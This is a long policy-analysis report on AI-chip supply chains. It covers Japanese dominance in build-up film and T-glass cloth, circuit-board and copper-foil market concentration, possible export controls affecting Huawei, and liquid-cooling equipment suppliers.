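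In build-up film, Ajinomoto's share alone gives a concentration index of 9,025, higher than the figure for TSMC's share of advanced packaging. GII Research estimates that 98.66 per cent of the film is made in Japan, so grouping suppliers by country raises the index to more than 9,700. ABF stands for Ajinomoto Build-up Film and is the company's trademark. Defining the market to include rival films would leave concentration much the same, because only one other company, Japan's Sekisui Chemical, supplies such a film for advanced substrates at scale.

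Most estimates put Nittobo's share of T-glass at about 90 per cent. A lower figure in circulation, "over 70 per cent", comes from Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage* and refers to three Japanese companies' combined share of the much broader glass fibre market. Even if rivals eventually cut Nittobo's share of T-glass to 70 per cent, the index would be at least 4,900.

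### When the shortages should end

Makers of copper-clad laminate have struggled to get enough glass cloth for nearly three years, according to 小島 (2026) in the Toyo Keizai article *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports that T-glass prices rose by 20–30 per cent and that delivery times for laminate rose from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. Nvidia approached Nittobo directly, which was unusual because Nittobo sells to laminate makers.

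Nittobo is spending 15 billion yen to enlarge its Fukushima plant, which should begin to ease the shortage in mid-2027. Another 20 billion yen will bring T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. Analysts cited in 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026) expect supply in fiscal 2029 to be about a fifth higher than in 2028. Together, these figures imply that capacity will have roughly tripled by 2028.

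Zhongtai forecasts that demand for film will slightly more than double between 2025 and 2028. Demand for cloth won't follow exactly the same path, since it depends on the area and thickness of the core, not the number of built-up layers. But if Nittobo keeps to its schedule, its capacity should grow faster than demand, and the worst of the shortage should end around 2028. That fits Wang's (2026) view in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*. Nittobo plans to raise prices as the new capacity arrives, so it evidently doesn't expect a glut.

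Film could stay scarce for longer. In June 2026 Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said that existing capacity would meet forecast demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). By August, Song reports, Ajinomoto's lines were running at almost full capacity and the company was prioritizing film for AI and other high-specification products. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that construction of the company's next plant, in Gifu Prefecture, will not begin until 2028. Unless Ajinomoto can make much more film at its two existing plants, demand may exceed supply for several years.

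American companies have protected their supply by buying ahead. Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Ibiden is investing another 151 billion yen in response, and Chiang (2026) reports in *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* that the resulting capacity will be available in 2029. Until then, Chinese accelerator makers will find it hard to buy large substrates abroad, even without an export control.

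### Copying the materials

More capacity in Japan would not help a buyer that Japan refused to supply. Such a refusal would keep the materials from the buyer for long only if other companies found them hard to copy. A shortage is poor evidence that they are hard to copy, because even simple products run short when demand triples.

The evidence that T-glass is hard to copy is fairly strong. Manufacturers melt it at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees, draw it into fine yarn and weave the yarn into very thin cloth. Nittobo has its own glass composition and melts the raw materials directly into fibre, which is cheaper than the usual method but harder to control. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan Glass, China's Grace Fabric and several other Chinese companies have tried to make similar cloth, but that their yields have been too low to make them serious competitors.

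By 2027 Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics should weave about 20 per cent of Nittobo's cloth under contract, but it does not need to know how to make the glass to do this. Nittobo is also doubling its own yarn output in Taiwan. These arrangements give Taiwan's government some jurisdiction over the supply chain, but they do not give buyers a source independent of Nittobo. According to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026), a second group of suppliers is forming around Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and another Taiwanese company, Fulltech, but their new capacity will matter only once yields improve and customers approve the cloth.

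Because of the shortage, these companies are getting help they might not otherwise have had. Apple, which needs the cloth for phones, reportedly asked Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, a Japanese laminate supplier, to oversee a Chinese firm's development of a substitute. If that work succeeds, an American customer and a Japanese supplier will have helped China escape a possible Japanese export control on the cloth.

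Manufacturers could also use quartz cloth, which expands even less than T-glass and absorbs less of the signal, but it costs more and is so hard that it causes problems in drilling and pressing. In late 2025, TrendForce said it was still confined to laboratory trials. By February 2026, Asahi Kasei was aiming for mass production within the year and Shin-Etsu Chemical was preparing for large volumes, so the leading suppliers would include two more Japanese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese quartz cloth has passed Nvidia's certification, but approval for use in a circuit board would not show that it can replace T-glass in a large substrate.

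A more radical change is to replace the core of cloth and resin with a solid sheet of glass. Tom's Hardware says that AMD and Qualcomm are adopting glass substrates. A glass core would remove much of the need for T-glass, but manufacturers would still use film to build the wiring on both sides. Zhongtai expects this design to increase demand for film, so a manufacturer that used it to reduce its dependence on Nittobo would depend more on Ajinomoto.

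Sekisui also makes the film and supplies it to the substrate makers Toppan, in Japan, and Nan Ya PCB, in Taiwan. This weakens Ajinomoto's monopoly but not Japan's position, since both film makers are Japanese. A Chinese company would have to learn to make the film itself. Ajinomoto mixes resin, hardener and tiny silica spheres in proportions that must satisfy several requirements at once, including low expansion, low signal loss and strong adhesion to copper. According to Zhongtai, the silica particles must be sorted to within half a micrometre, and Chinese coating equipment cannot yet produce the smoothness the process requires. More than a hundred core patents add a legal barrier, though Chinese courts might be reluctant to enforce them for a supplier that had stopped selling to China.

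China has many film makers, but they are small, and the country makes less than 5 per cent of the film it uses. The market study *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)* names thirteen producers, nine of them in mainland China. Zhongtai reports that Huazheng New Material and a subsidiary of Lotus Holdings each supply a film in small batches, while customers are still testing samples from several other companies.

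### What Huawei would lose

Huawei does not disclose who supplies its Ascend substrates. An Ascend 910C package contains two large processor dies and several stacks of memory, so it needs a large, dense substrate much like those under American accelerators. Tom's Hardware says Japanese glass-cloth makers have traditionally avoided customers that deal with Huawei and ZTE. If so, Huawei may already rely on inferior cloth or on indirect purchases. But the article gives little support for the claim. Nittobo would also find such a policy hard to enforce, because its cloth passes through a laminate maker and a substrate maker before it reaches a chip company.

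The amount of film involved is surprisingly small. Suppose each accelerator needs a substrate 80 millimetres square with nine built-up layers on each side:

0.08 m × 0.08 m × 18 layers ≈ 0.115 m² of film

The 1.2 million Ascend chips that Goujon and colleagues considered possible in 2027 would need about 138,000 square metres of film, or 1 per cent of world demand in 2024. GII Research values the 2024 film market at $514 million, or about $36 a square metre. At that price, the film would cost around $4 per accelerator and around $5 million for all 1.2 million. Waste could easily double these figures, and the best film costs more than the average, but an accelerator worth thousands of dollars would still depend on a few dollars' worth of film.

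A partial restriction would therefore accomplish very little. In August 2026 Ajinomoto told customers in mainland China that it would supply 30 per cent less film, according to Zhongtai. If Beijing directed the remaining 70 per cent to accelerators first, other products would absorb the whole cut. Only a nearly complete embargo could stop Ascend production, and the film would be easy to smuggle. Even with its protective sheets, it is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so 138,000 square metres would fit in one shipping container. The container would have to be refrigerated because the resin slowly hardens when warm, which also makes it impractical to stockpile film for years.

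Chinese factories may be able to make enough film, but it may not be good enough. If 98.66 per cent of the world's film came from Japan in 2024, Taiwan and mainland China together made about 190,000 square metres, more than the 138,000 in the calculation above. Most of that film probably went into simpler substrates. Huawei could tolerate a poor yield at $4 a substrate if testing caught every fault early. Faults are expensive when they appear after the processors and high-bandwidth memory are in place, for example if a layer peels or a joint cracks. A film embargo would therefore waste some high-bandwidth memory, which is the memory China finds hardest to get.

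Huawei could also replace one large package with two smaller ones, which would warp less and could use coarser wiring. However, the processors would communicate more slowly and the packages would take up more board space. Huawei has already accepted similar tradeoffs in the CloudMatrix 384.

Japan would need help from other governments too. If Japanese companies stopped selling film to mainland Chinese substrate makers, Huawei could try to buy finished substrates that factories in Taiwan, South Korea or Austria make with Japanese film. American orders fill those factories' capacity for now. Once they have spare capacity, Japan would have to attach conditions to its film exports or persuade the other governments to control substrate exports as well.

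Losing Japanese film and cloth would probably hurt Huawei more than losing foreign lasers, because Chinese laser makers already produce in volume while Chinese film makers are just starting. The loss might reduce Huawei's output and yields for a year or two. This is a judgement based on the current state of Chinese suppliers, since nobody has published how long they would need to qualify film for a large accelerator. The additional loss would be smaller while a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Ascend production.

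Film is also more promising than cloth for monitoring. Ajinomoto sells to substrate makers and works directly with chip companies on future designs, so it may know which mainland factories are preparing to build large substrates. Servers and network equipment accounted for 70 per cent of demand for its film in fiscal 2025, up from 40 per cent in fiscal 2017. But an order for film does not show whether it will be used for accelerators, ordinary server processors or network switches. And when a Chinese factory switches to domestic film, as the August cut encourages, its purchases no longer appear in Ajinomoto's records.

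### The cost to phones and memory

T-glass also goes into the thinner substrates under phone processors and memory chips, which use a resin called BT instead of build-up film. Makers of AI substrates can pay more, so they have been taking cloth from this market. Goldman Sachs, cited by TrendForce, predicted in late 2025 that BT substrate makers would be short of T-glass by a double-digit percentage for months. Apple sent staff to Japan and asked government officials for help to get more. Qualcomm visited Unitika, a smaller Japanese maker of thin cloth, though Unitika's output is too low to ease the shortage much.

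A Japanese ban on all T-glass exports to China would therefore reach far beyond AI, to Chinese phone and memory companies and any foreign company whose chips Chinese factories package. Officials could limit the damage by restricting only the thick cloth, which goes mainly into packages for graphics and server processors, and still allowing exports of the ultra-thin cloth used in phones. Substrate makers might get round the limit by stacking several thin sheets, though this would be slower and more expensive. Controls on build-up film would have a narrower effect, because personal computers account for only about 20 per cent of Ajinomoto's demand and most of the rest is servers and network equipment.

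During a shortage, though, a ban would also benefit some companies. Nittobo and Ajinomoto could immediately sell the withheld material to other buyers, and Apple and Nvidia would welcome the extra supply.

### Whether Tokyo would act

Japan's main export controls are a list of goods and technologies that need a licence. The chip-related entries cover advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and apply to every destination, according to Timewell, a company that sells export-compliance tools. Build-up film and T-glass do not appear to be on the list, and Timewell found that an amendment in June 2026 left the listed items unchanged. Tokyo could add both materials, but it would then have to license sales to Taiwan and South Korea, where many substrate makers are, although broad licences for trusted buyers would reduce the paperwork.

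Tokyo can also restrict particular recipients. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* reports that one expansion of Japan's list of foreign organisations raised the number of Chinese entries to about 110. Japanese officials say these measures are meant to prevent military use, and a ban on film for commercial AI chips would stretch that purpose. Under a third power, over know-how, companies must notify the government before transferring certain technologies abroad, and the law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the minister may then "inform" an exporter that it needs a licence. If Tokyo added film or glass production to those technologies, it could slow Chinese imitation without stopping any shipments.

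Political conditions favour a control more than they did two years ago. Japan's relations with China have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China restricted exports to Japanese military users in January 2026 and added 20 Japanese organisations to its control list in June, as CIRS Group's *MOFCOM Adds 20 Japanese Entities to Export Control List, Halting Dual-Use Exports* reports. In September China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Japan. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Tokyo protested and promised to "respond appropriately". Japan has used chip materials as leverage before, against South Korea in 2019.

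There is no sign that Tokyo ordered Ajinomoto's August cut in film supply to China, although James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, notes that it followed new Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Ajinomoto cited an expected shortage of capacity, and its lines were nearly full. If mainland factories mostly make simpler substrates, a company that favours high-specification film will send them less.

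Ajinomoto has its own reasons to oppose an embargo. According to 이 (2026), in *[반도체 진주, 일본서 캔다] 아지노모토 ②버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*, the company refused to raise its prices steeply because it was concerned about how long its monopoly would last. High prices attract competitors, and an embargo would attract them faster because Chinese buyers would have to accept whatever film they could get. Japanese manufacturers in general also have to fear that Beijing might retaliate by withholding rare earths or other goods.

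The case for a ban will also weaken after about 2028. Until then, Japanese suppliers could replace lost Chinese sales almost immediately, and Chinese film makers will still be learning to produce in volume. After that, Nittobo will have three times as much cloth to sell, and a ban would cost it more and deny China less.

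## High-layer circuit boards

Circuit boards have far more suppliers than build-up film. More than 2,500 companies make them, and dozens can make the complex boards that AI servers need. Chinese companies lead the market and supply Nvidia, so the United States can't deny boards to China. Japan may have some leverage, though, through the copper foil and glass cloth used in the boards.

### How an AI board differs from an ordinary one

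Board makers etch wiring into thin sheets of copper-clad laminate, which also forms a substrate's core. They stack the sheets with uncured resin between them and press the stack under heat. Copper-plated holes connect the layers. Victory Giant Technology's *Global Offering*, the 2026 prospectus of a Chinese board maker, counts boards with eight or more layers as high-layer and associates AI computing mainly with 14 or more. An accelerator package has thousands of contacts, and extra layers provide more routes for their wires and for power.

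Each added layer makes alignment harder, because the sheets stretch and shrink slightly in the press and a hole must hit a small copper pad on every layer it connects. The holes also get deeper as the board gets thicker. A 0.2-millimetre hole through a 4-millimetre board is twenty times as deep as it is wide, so drill bits break, debris clogs the hole and the plating may not coat the middle. In a 2026 report, the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association and the research institute ITRI forecast that world sales of drill bits would rise 29 per cent this year to $1.11 billion, partly because small holes wear the bits out faster.

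Makers save space with high-density interconnect (HDI), which uses shallow holes that join only some of the layers. Victory Giant mass-produces a 24-layer HDI board with 12 layers in the centre and six more on each side. If the maker adds one layer to each side at a time, the board goes through the press seven times, once for the centre and six times for the outer layers, and a mistake in the last pressing wastes all the earlier work.

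Fast signals need better materials as well. A 200-gigabit PAM4 lane sends about 100 billion pulses a second, so the board must carry frequencies of roughly 50 gigahertz. The resin and glass absorb more of the signal as the frequency rises, which is why makers use low-loss resin and either special glass cloth or quartz cloth. The copper matters too, because a high-frequency current flows only near the surface of the metal. For a frequency *f* in gigahertz, the depth of that layer in copper is approximately

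depth ≈ 2.1 micrometres / √*f*

At 50 gigahertz, current flows mostly within about 0.3 micrometres of the copper's surface. Ordinary foil is much rougher than that because bumps help the resin grip, but current loses energy as it follows the bumps. HVLP4 foil has a roughness of about 0.5 micrometres but is difficult to make. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025) reports that moving to such high grades cuts manufacturers' yields by about half.

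### Replacing cables with boards

Nvidia's Rubin systems, scheduled for launch by the end of 2026, rely more on circuit boards than their predecessors did. Dozens of cables connected the components inside each GB200 or GB300 compute tray, the drawer that holds the accelerators. In the Rubin tray, components plug into a midplane, a board across the middle. Fast Company Middle East reports that two cables remain, one for power and one for networking. Nvidia says the change makes trays faster to assemble and easier to service. TrendForce puts the Rubin switch tray's board at 24 layers and the midplane and some networking boards at up to 104, and estimates that the boards in each server are worth more than twice as much as before.

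Cables still connect the trays. Nvidia plans to replace them with a single large backplane in Kyber, a rack for 144 Rubin Ultra packages. Trade analyses cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describe three 26-layer sections pressed into one 78-layer board of nearly a square metre, with gaps of 25 micrometres or less between wires. The same connections would take more than 20,000 cables.

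SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that trouble manufacturing this board had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact. If the report is right, even the industry's richest buyer can't quickly get a board at the limit of what factories can make. But the consequences are limited, because Nvidia can keep putting 72 packages in its existing cabled rack. Its customers would miss the chance to link more accelerators with copper instead of optics.

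### Who makes the boards

The table shows the leading suppliers by headquarters. The AI figures come from Victory Giant's prospectus, which relies on research the company paid for.

| Maker | Headquarters | AI and high-performance computing boards, January–June 2025 | Boards with 22 or more layers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory Giant | China | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| WUS | China | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Shennan Circuits | China | 5.3% | 13.2% |
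| TTM | United States | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| Largest Taiwanese maker in each market | Taiwan | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| HHI | | 320–390 | 790–1,170 |

About 50 to 70 companies make boards with 22 or more layers in significant quantities. The five in the table had 62.3 per cent of sales in 2025, and none of the others can be larger than the fifth. The range for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) follows from those facts:

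Lowest: 14.9² + 13.2² + 12.2² + 11.1² + 10.9² ≈ 790

Highest: 790 + (3 × 10.9²) + 5² ≈ 1,170

Both figures are far below the American threshold of 1,800. Estimates of individual shares vary. GMT8 Press estimates WUS's share of this market at 25.3 per cent for the 18 months to June 2025, but using that share would still leave the index below 1,500.

Victory Giant's prospectus also puts its share of complex HDI boards for AI at 44.6 per cent, which would imply an index above 2,000. That figure is hard to believe, because the ten companies ranked have only 54 per cent of the market together and the tenth has 0.2 per cent, so about 200 smaller makers would have to share the rest. More probably, the ranking omits some large suppliers or overstates the size of the market.

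Grouping the makers of boards with 22 or more layers by country raises the index to at least 1,800, mostly because the three Chinese companies together have 39 per cent of the market. Taiwan is stronger in data-centre boards as a whole than in these high-layer boards. Its three companies in the top ten had about 17 per cent of the overall data-centre board market in 2025, compared with 27 per cent for five Chinese companies.

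Very little production remains in the United States. Huxiu's *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says the American share of the world's circuit boards has fallen from 30 per cent to 4 per cent and that fewer than 145 manufacturers are left. The US government could rely on TTM less in a crisis than the company's position in the table suggests, because TTM also has factories in China and is still investing in them.

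### Laminate, foil and cloth

Laminate is somewhat more concentrated than boards, but mainland China has its own suppliers. The Taiwanese association and ITRI put the 2025 market share of Elite Material, the world leader, at 18.9 per cent, and that of all Taiwanese companies together at 37.4 per cent. If no rival is larger than Elite Material, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between about 360 and 1,800, a range too wide to be of much use.

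The five largest producers of AI-server laminate alone take 68.7 per cent of revenue according to GII Korea, and about 80 per cent according to MarketPublishers' *Global AI Server Copper Clad Laminate (CCL) Supply, Demand and Key Producers*. If the five were equal in size, they would contribute 940 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at the lower share and 1,280 at the higher. The true index could be much higher, but neither vendor gives the individual shares needed to calculate it. Both list Guangdong's Sytech among the leading producers, alongside Panasonic of Japan, Doosan of South Korea and Elite Material, so Chinese board makers would still have at least one established source under a foreign embargo.

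Smooth (HVLP) copper foil is a better candidate for denial. Japanese companies supply more than 60 per cent of it and Taiwan's Co-Tech supplies 10.3 per cent, so the concentration index by country is at least 3,700. Calculating the index by company would require each Japanese firm's share. Low-loss glass cloth may be at least as concentrated, since Nittobo supplies 60–70 per cent of one leading type, NER glass, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages*.

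Chinese companies are already copying the foil. SMM's *HVLP Copper Foil Sees Demand Surge; China Accelerates Import Substitution* (2025) reports that Tongguan Copper Foil was mass-producing the first four generations by September 2025, and that Defu Technology was developing the fifth. Nvidia's Rubin boards use the fourth. Tongguan is further along than the Chinese companies working on build-up film, which are still at an early stage, though mass production doesn't prove that its foil is good enough for every AI board or that the company makes enough of it.

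Japan's largest planned addition to capacity will not affect this contest soon. Mitsui Kinzoku expects to open a plant next to its existing one in Malaysia in 2031, which will make 1,200 tonnes of its smooth VSP foil a month, according to Reuters' *Mitsui Kinzoku to build new Malaysia copper foil plant* (2026). That is 14,400 tonnes a year, compared with world HVLP capacity of 23,400 tonnes in 2025. Because the plant will be in Malaysia, Japan might need Malaysia's help to control exports from it.

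### How quickly other makers could take over

An ordinary board maker can move into high-end boards, but it takes years. Victory Giant set up its HDI division in 2019, entered the supply chain for Nvidia's H-series accelerators in 2023 and became a tier-one supplier in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. In the first half of 2025 it sold 3.9 billion yuan of boards for AI and high-performance computing, more than five times as much as in all of 2024. Winning customers' approval seems to have slowed the company more than building factories did, though Victory Giant is an unusually successful case.

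Large customers are slow to approve a board maker because they audit its technology, inspect its factories and test its boards for long periods. Dixon's *AI Servers Are Reshaping the Entire Electronics Supply Chain* adds that a company that can make a prototype may still be unable to build thousands of identical systems a month.

An established maker can expand sooner. WUS expects one new plant to begin commercial production within 12 months of starting construction, according to Yicai Global's *Wus Printed Circuit Rises After Unveiling USD300 Million High-End PCB Investment*. Huxiu says TTM needs about four years to bring a new factory in the United States from investment to full production. Part of the difference is that first production comes well before full production, but American makers also lack the nearby suppliers of materials and equipment that Chinese makers have.

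A builder who could get only simpler boards would need more of them. Two 12-layer boards hold roughly as much wiring as one 24-layer board, but signals between them must cross connectors or cables, which weaken the signal, take up space and sometimes fail. The builder could send data more slowly over each wire, which would permit cheaper laminate and rougher foil but require more wires to carry the same data. These drawbacks are probably tolerable, since Nvidia's GB200 racks already use many cables.

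### Who could deny boards to whom

Even if the American rules on supercomputers cover some finished boards, Huawei has little reason to buy American boards because several of the world's largest makers are Chinese.

A Japanese embargo on smooth foil and low-loss cloth would do more harm, at least until Chinese substitutes improved. But much of that harm would fall on American companies, because Victory Giant makes boards for Nvidia. Japan could license the materials only for boards that are exported, but this would require Chinese cooperation, as would the similar scheme for signal processors. Huawei could also adapt to an embargo by lowering its signalling speeds and using the best domestic foil.

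Export controls might be more useful on board-making equipment than on the boards themselves. Chinese makers of data-centre boards rely mainly on imported precision machinery, including laser drills, and long waits for it are already delaying their expansion. Controls could lengthen those delays, but they would not stop the machines already in Chinese factories, which can make far more boards than Huawei needs if Beijing is willing to sacrifice exports.

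China is better able than the United States to cut off the supply of boards. If Beijing stopped exports of complex boards, American buyers would lose supply from the three Chinese companies that together hold 39 per cent of the market, along with whatever TTM and Taiwanese companies make in mainland factories. Manufacturers elsewhere would need time to add capacity and win approval. As with transceivers, Chinese makers would also lose some of their best customers.

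Boards could be quite informative for monitoring, because manufacturers make them to each customer's design. A company that makes the main board for an Ascend server knows roughly how many servers its customer plans to build, but its factory is probably in China, where the US government can't demand its records. Total sales of data-centre boards are much less informative, because AI servers and other high-performance computers made up only about 35 per cent of them in 2025. Switches and routers made up 37 per cent, and general-purpose servers 22 per cent.

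### The Pentagon's limits on Chinese boards

American policy mostly aims to reduce dependence on foreign boards. Section 841 of the defence authorisation act for 2021 barred the Pentagon from buying certain boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The original text, reproduced in Wifcon's *Additional Requirements Pertaining to Printed Circuit Boards*, set the ban to start on 1 January 2023. A year after passing the act, Congress postponed the ban to 1 January 2027 and extended it to some commercial products.

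The U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* currently limits the ban to boards in devices that route, connect, transmit or secure data and that commonly connect to a network. To be covered, a board must also perform a critical function in a non-commercial product, or belong to a defence system or another system that the contract identifies as sensitive for national security. Payroll and similar office systems don't count as defence systems. The Pentagon can waive the ban if it finds no significant security concern, needs the waiver for national security and can't get suitable boards elsewhere at a reasonable cost.

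The January date will also have little immediate effect, because the law covers only contracts that the Pentagon signs after issuing a final rule. As of July 2026, it had issued only an advance notice asking for comments by 31 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026). In the notice, the Pentagon said it intended to use its power to exempt commercial products that meet its security standards.

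The Pentagon plans to focus on where the bare board is fabricated, according to Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026). The ban would therefore cover boards from TTM's Chinese factories, even though TTM is an American company. Contractors seeking a waiver would have to document the origin of the materials and machinery, send the boards to an approved assembler for independent testing, and obtain certifications that the Pentagon expects to take 3 to 16 months.

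Huxiu reports that board makers and their customers disagree about when the Pentagon should exclude Chinese boards. The Printed Circuit Board Association of America wants no further delay, while the Information Technology Industry Council wants 36 more months for commercial products after the final rule. Citi, cited by Huxiu, values the world market for aerospace and defence boards at about $1.4 billion, less than 2 per cent of all circuit-board sales, and expects the ban to affect less than 1 per cent of demand for Chinese boards. Defence orders are too small to pay for an American industry that could supply AI data centres, and the ban still allows Nvidia to buy from Victory Giant for commercial servers.

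## Liquid cooling equipment

Liquid cooling requires more common skills than the other components around the chip do. Car makers, chemical plants and air-conditioning companies have worked with pumps, valves and heat exchangers for decades. But dense AI racks cannot run without this equipment, and in 2024 a shortage of $40 hose couplings delayed $800 million of server sales. How that shortage ended is the best evidence of how much leverage cooling equipment could give a government.

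### How the loop works

A cold plate is a copper block pressed against each chip. The channels inside it are only about 0.2 millimetres wide, according to Zhou (2026), *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In*. Heat passes less easily from metal to liquid than from metal to metal, so the plate needs many narrow channels to bring as much coolant as possible into contact with the copper. But narrow channels clog easily and resist the flow of coolant.

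Manifolds, upright pipes at the back of the rack, distribute cool liquid to each server tray and collect it when it is warm. Quick-disconnect couplings join the trays to the manifolds. Each half of a coupling contains a valve that springs shut as the halves separate, so a technician can pull out one tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. Zhou reports that a coupling must survive more than 5,000 connections without leaking.

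The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, where thin metal plates pass its heat to a separate loop of building water. Keeping the two liquids apart protects the cold plates from dirt in the building's pipes. The unit's controller adjusts pumps and valves to hold the flow within about 2 per cent of its target, and shuts off any circuit that leaks. Outside, the building water releases its heat through dry coolers, which blow air over the pipes, or through cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water.

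Many older data centres have no suitable water loop, but they can use a liquid-to-air unit, often called a sidecar, which stands beside the rack and blows the heat into the room for the air conditioning to remove. In *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025), TrendForce describes these units as a stopgap and expects units connected to building water to spread quickly from 2027.

### Why air cannot do the same job

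The flow a rack needs depends on its heat, the coolant's specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree) and how much the coolant may warm up on the way through:

flow = heat / (specific heat × temperature rise)

For a 120-kilowatt rack, water and a rise of 10 degrees:

120,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms a second ≈ 172 litres a minute

Operators often mix glycol into the water, which lowers its specific heat and raises the required flow a little. Letting the coolant warm by 20 degrees instead of 10 would halve the flow, but the last chips on the loop would run hotter. If the loop needs two bars of pressure and the pump is 50 per cent efficient, the pump draws about 1.1 kilowatts, only 1 per cent of the rack's power.

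A cubic metre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of air. To cool the same rack with the same temperature rise, fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air every second. Through a rack 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, that air would average 27 kilometres an hour, and it would move much faster between the fins of the heat sinks. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. If the fans in a 30-kilowatt rack used 1.5 kilowatts, pushing four times as much air through the same space would take about 64 times the power, or 96 kilowatts. That is nearly as much as the computers use, and all of it would turn into more heat.

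Zhou puts the practical limit for air at 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack. Futuriom's *The Datacenter Liquid Cooling Market Heats Up* (2025) cites a finding by the property company JLL that conventional room cooling stops being efficient at about 50 kilowatts. Nvidia's racks far exceed both limits. In Hewlett Packard Enterprise's version of the GB200 NVL72, liquid removes 115 of the 132 kilowatts and fans remove the other 17. The newer Vera Rubin racks have no fans. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies 227 kilowatts of cooling a rack, which would take about 325 litres of water a minute. The delayed Kyber rack would start at 600 kilowatts and need about 860 litres a minute.

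### Who makes the equipment

Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) estimates sales at close to $3 billion in 2025 and ranks the American company Vertiv first. Global Market Insights, another market-research firm, estimates that Vertiv has 11.3 per cent of the market and that the five largest suppliers together have 35 per cent. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 270 if the many smaller suppliers are tiny, and at most about 650 if they are nearly as large as the fifth-biggest. The markets for individual parts are more concentrated.

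| Market | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All liquid cooling equipment | Vertiv and Boyd (United States), Schneider Electric (France), Rittal and Stulz (Germany) | About 270–650 |
| Coolant distribution units | Vertiv and Boyd (United States), Delta (Taiwan) | Unknown |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | Parker Hannifin, CPC and Gates (United States), Stäubli (Switzerland), Danfoss (Denmark) | About 800–1,250 |
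| Cold plates for Nvidia's Vera Rubin | Four suppliers chosen by Nvidia | At least 2,500 |

The range for couplings combines two estimates. MarketsandMarkets' *UQD Coupling Market* puts the top five companies' share of sales at 63 to 73 per cent, while GII Research puts the top three's share at about 39 per cent. Both can be right only if each of the top five has about an eighth of the market.

The supply of cold plates is more concentrated because Nvidia limits the number of suppliers. Lee's *Nvidia standardizes Vera Rubin liquid cooling, names four cold plate suppliers* reports that Nvidia decided to buy Vera Rubin's cold plates centrally and named four makers in March 2026. The major cold-plate makers are Taiwan's Cooler Master, Asia Vital Components (AVC) and Auras, and America's Boyd, so Taiwan has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies. But there is little sign that cold plates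 are scarce. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that falling margins on standard plates are pushing Boyd and AVC into other cooling products. Nvidia's bargaining power may explain some of the fall in margins, but suppliers would have less reason to accept lower prices if they could not keep up with orders.

Taiwan's Jentech makes all the heat spreaders for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026). Heat spreaders are the metal lids that sit between the silicon and the cold plate. Nvidia had planned a two-piece lid but switched to a simpler one-piece design for now, partly because the substrate warped. Taiwan could delay Nvidia by stopping Jentech's exports, but this would give it no leverage over Huawei, whose chips use different lids.

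Larger industrial groups have been buying cooling companies. Eaton, which makes power equipment, agreed to pay $9.5 billion for Boyd's thermal business, which expected $1.5 billion of liquid cooling sales in 2026. tED Magazine's *Eaton Completes Acquisition Of Boyd’s Thermal Business* (2026) reports that the purchase closed in March. In July Ecolab (2026), an American water-treatment company, completed its purchase of Canada's CoolIT for about $4.75 billion. The buyers came mostly from outside the cooling business, so these deals changed the owners of two major suppliers without removing many competitors. Because Ecolab is American, Washington now has somewhat more influence over CoolIT.

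### The coupling shortage of 2024

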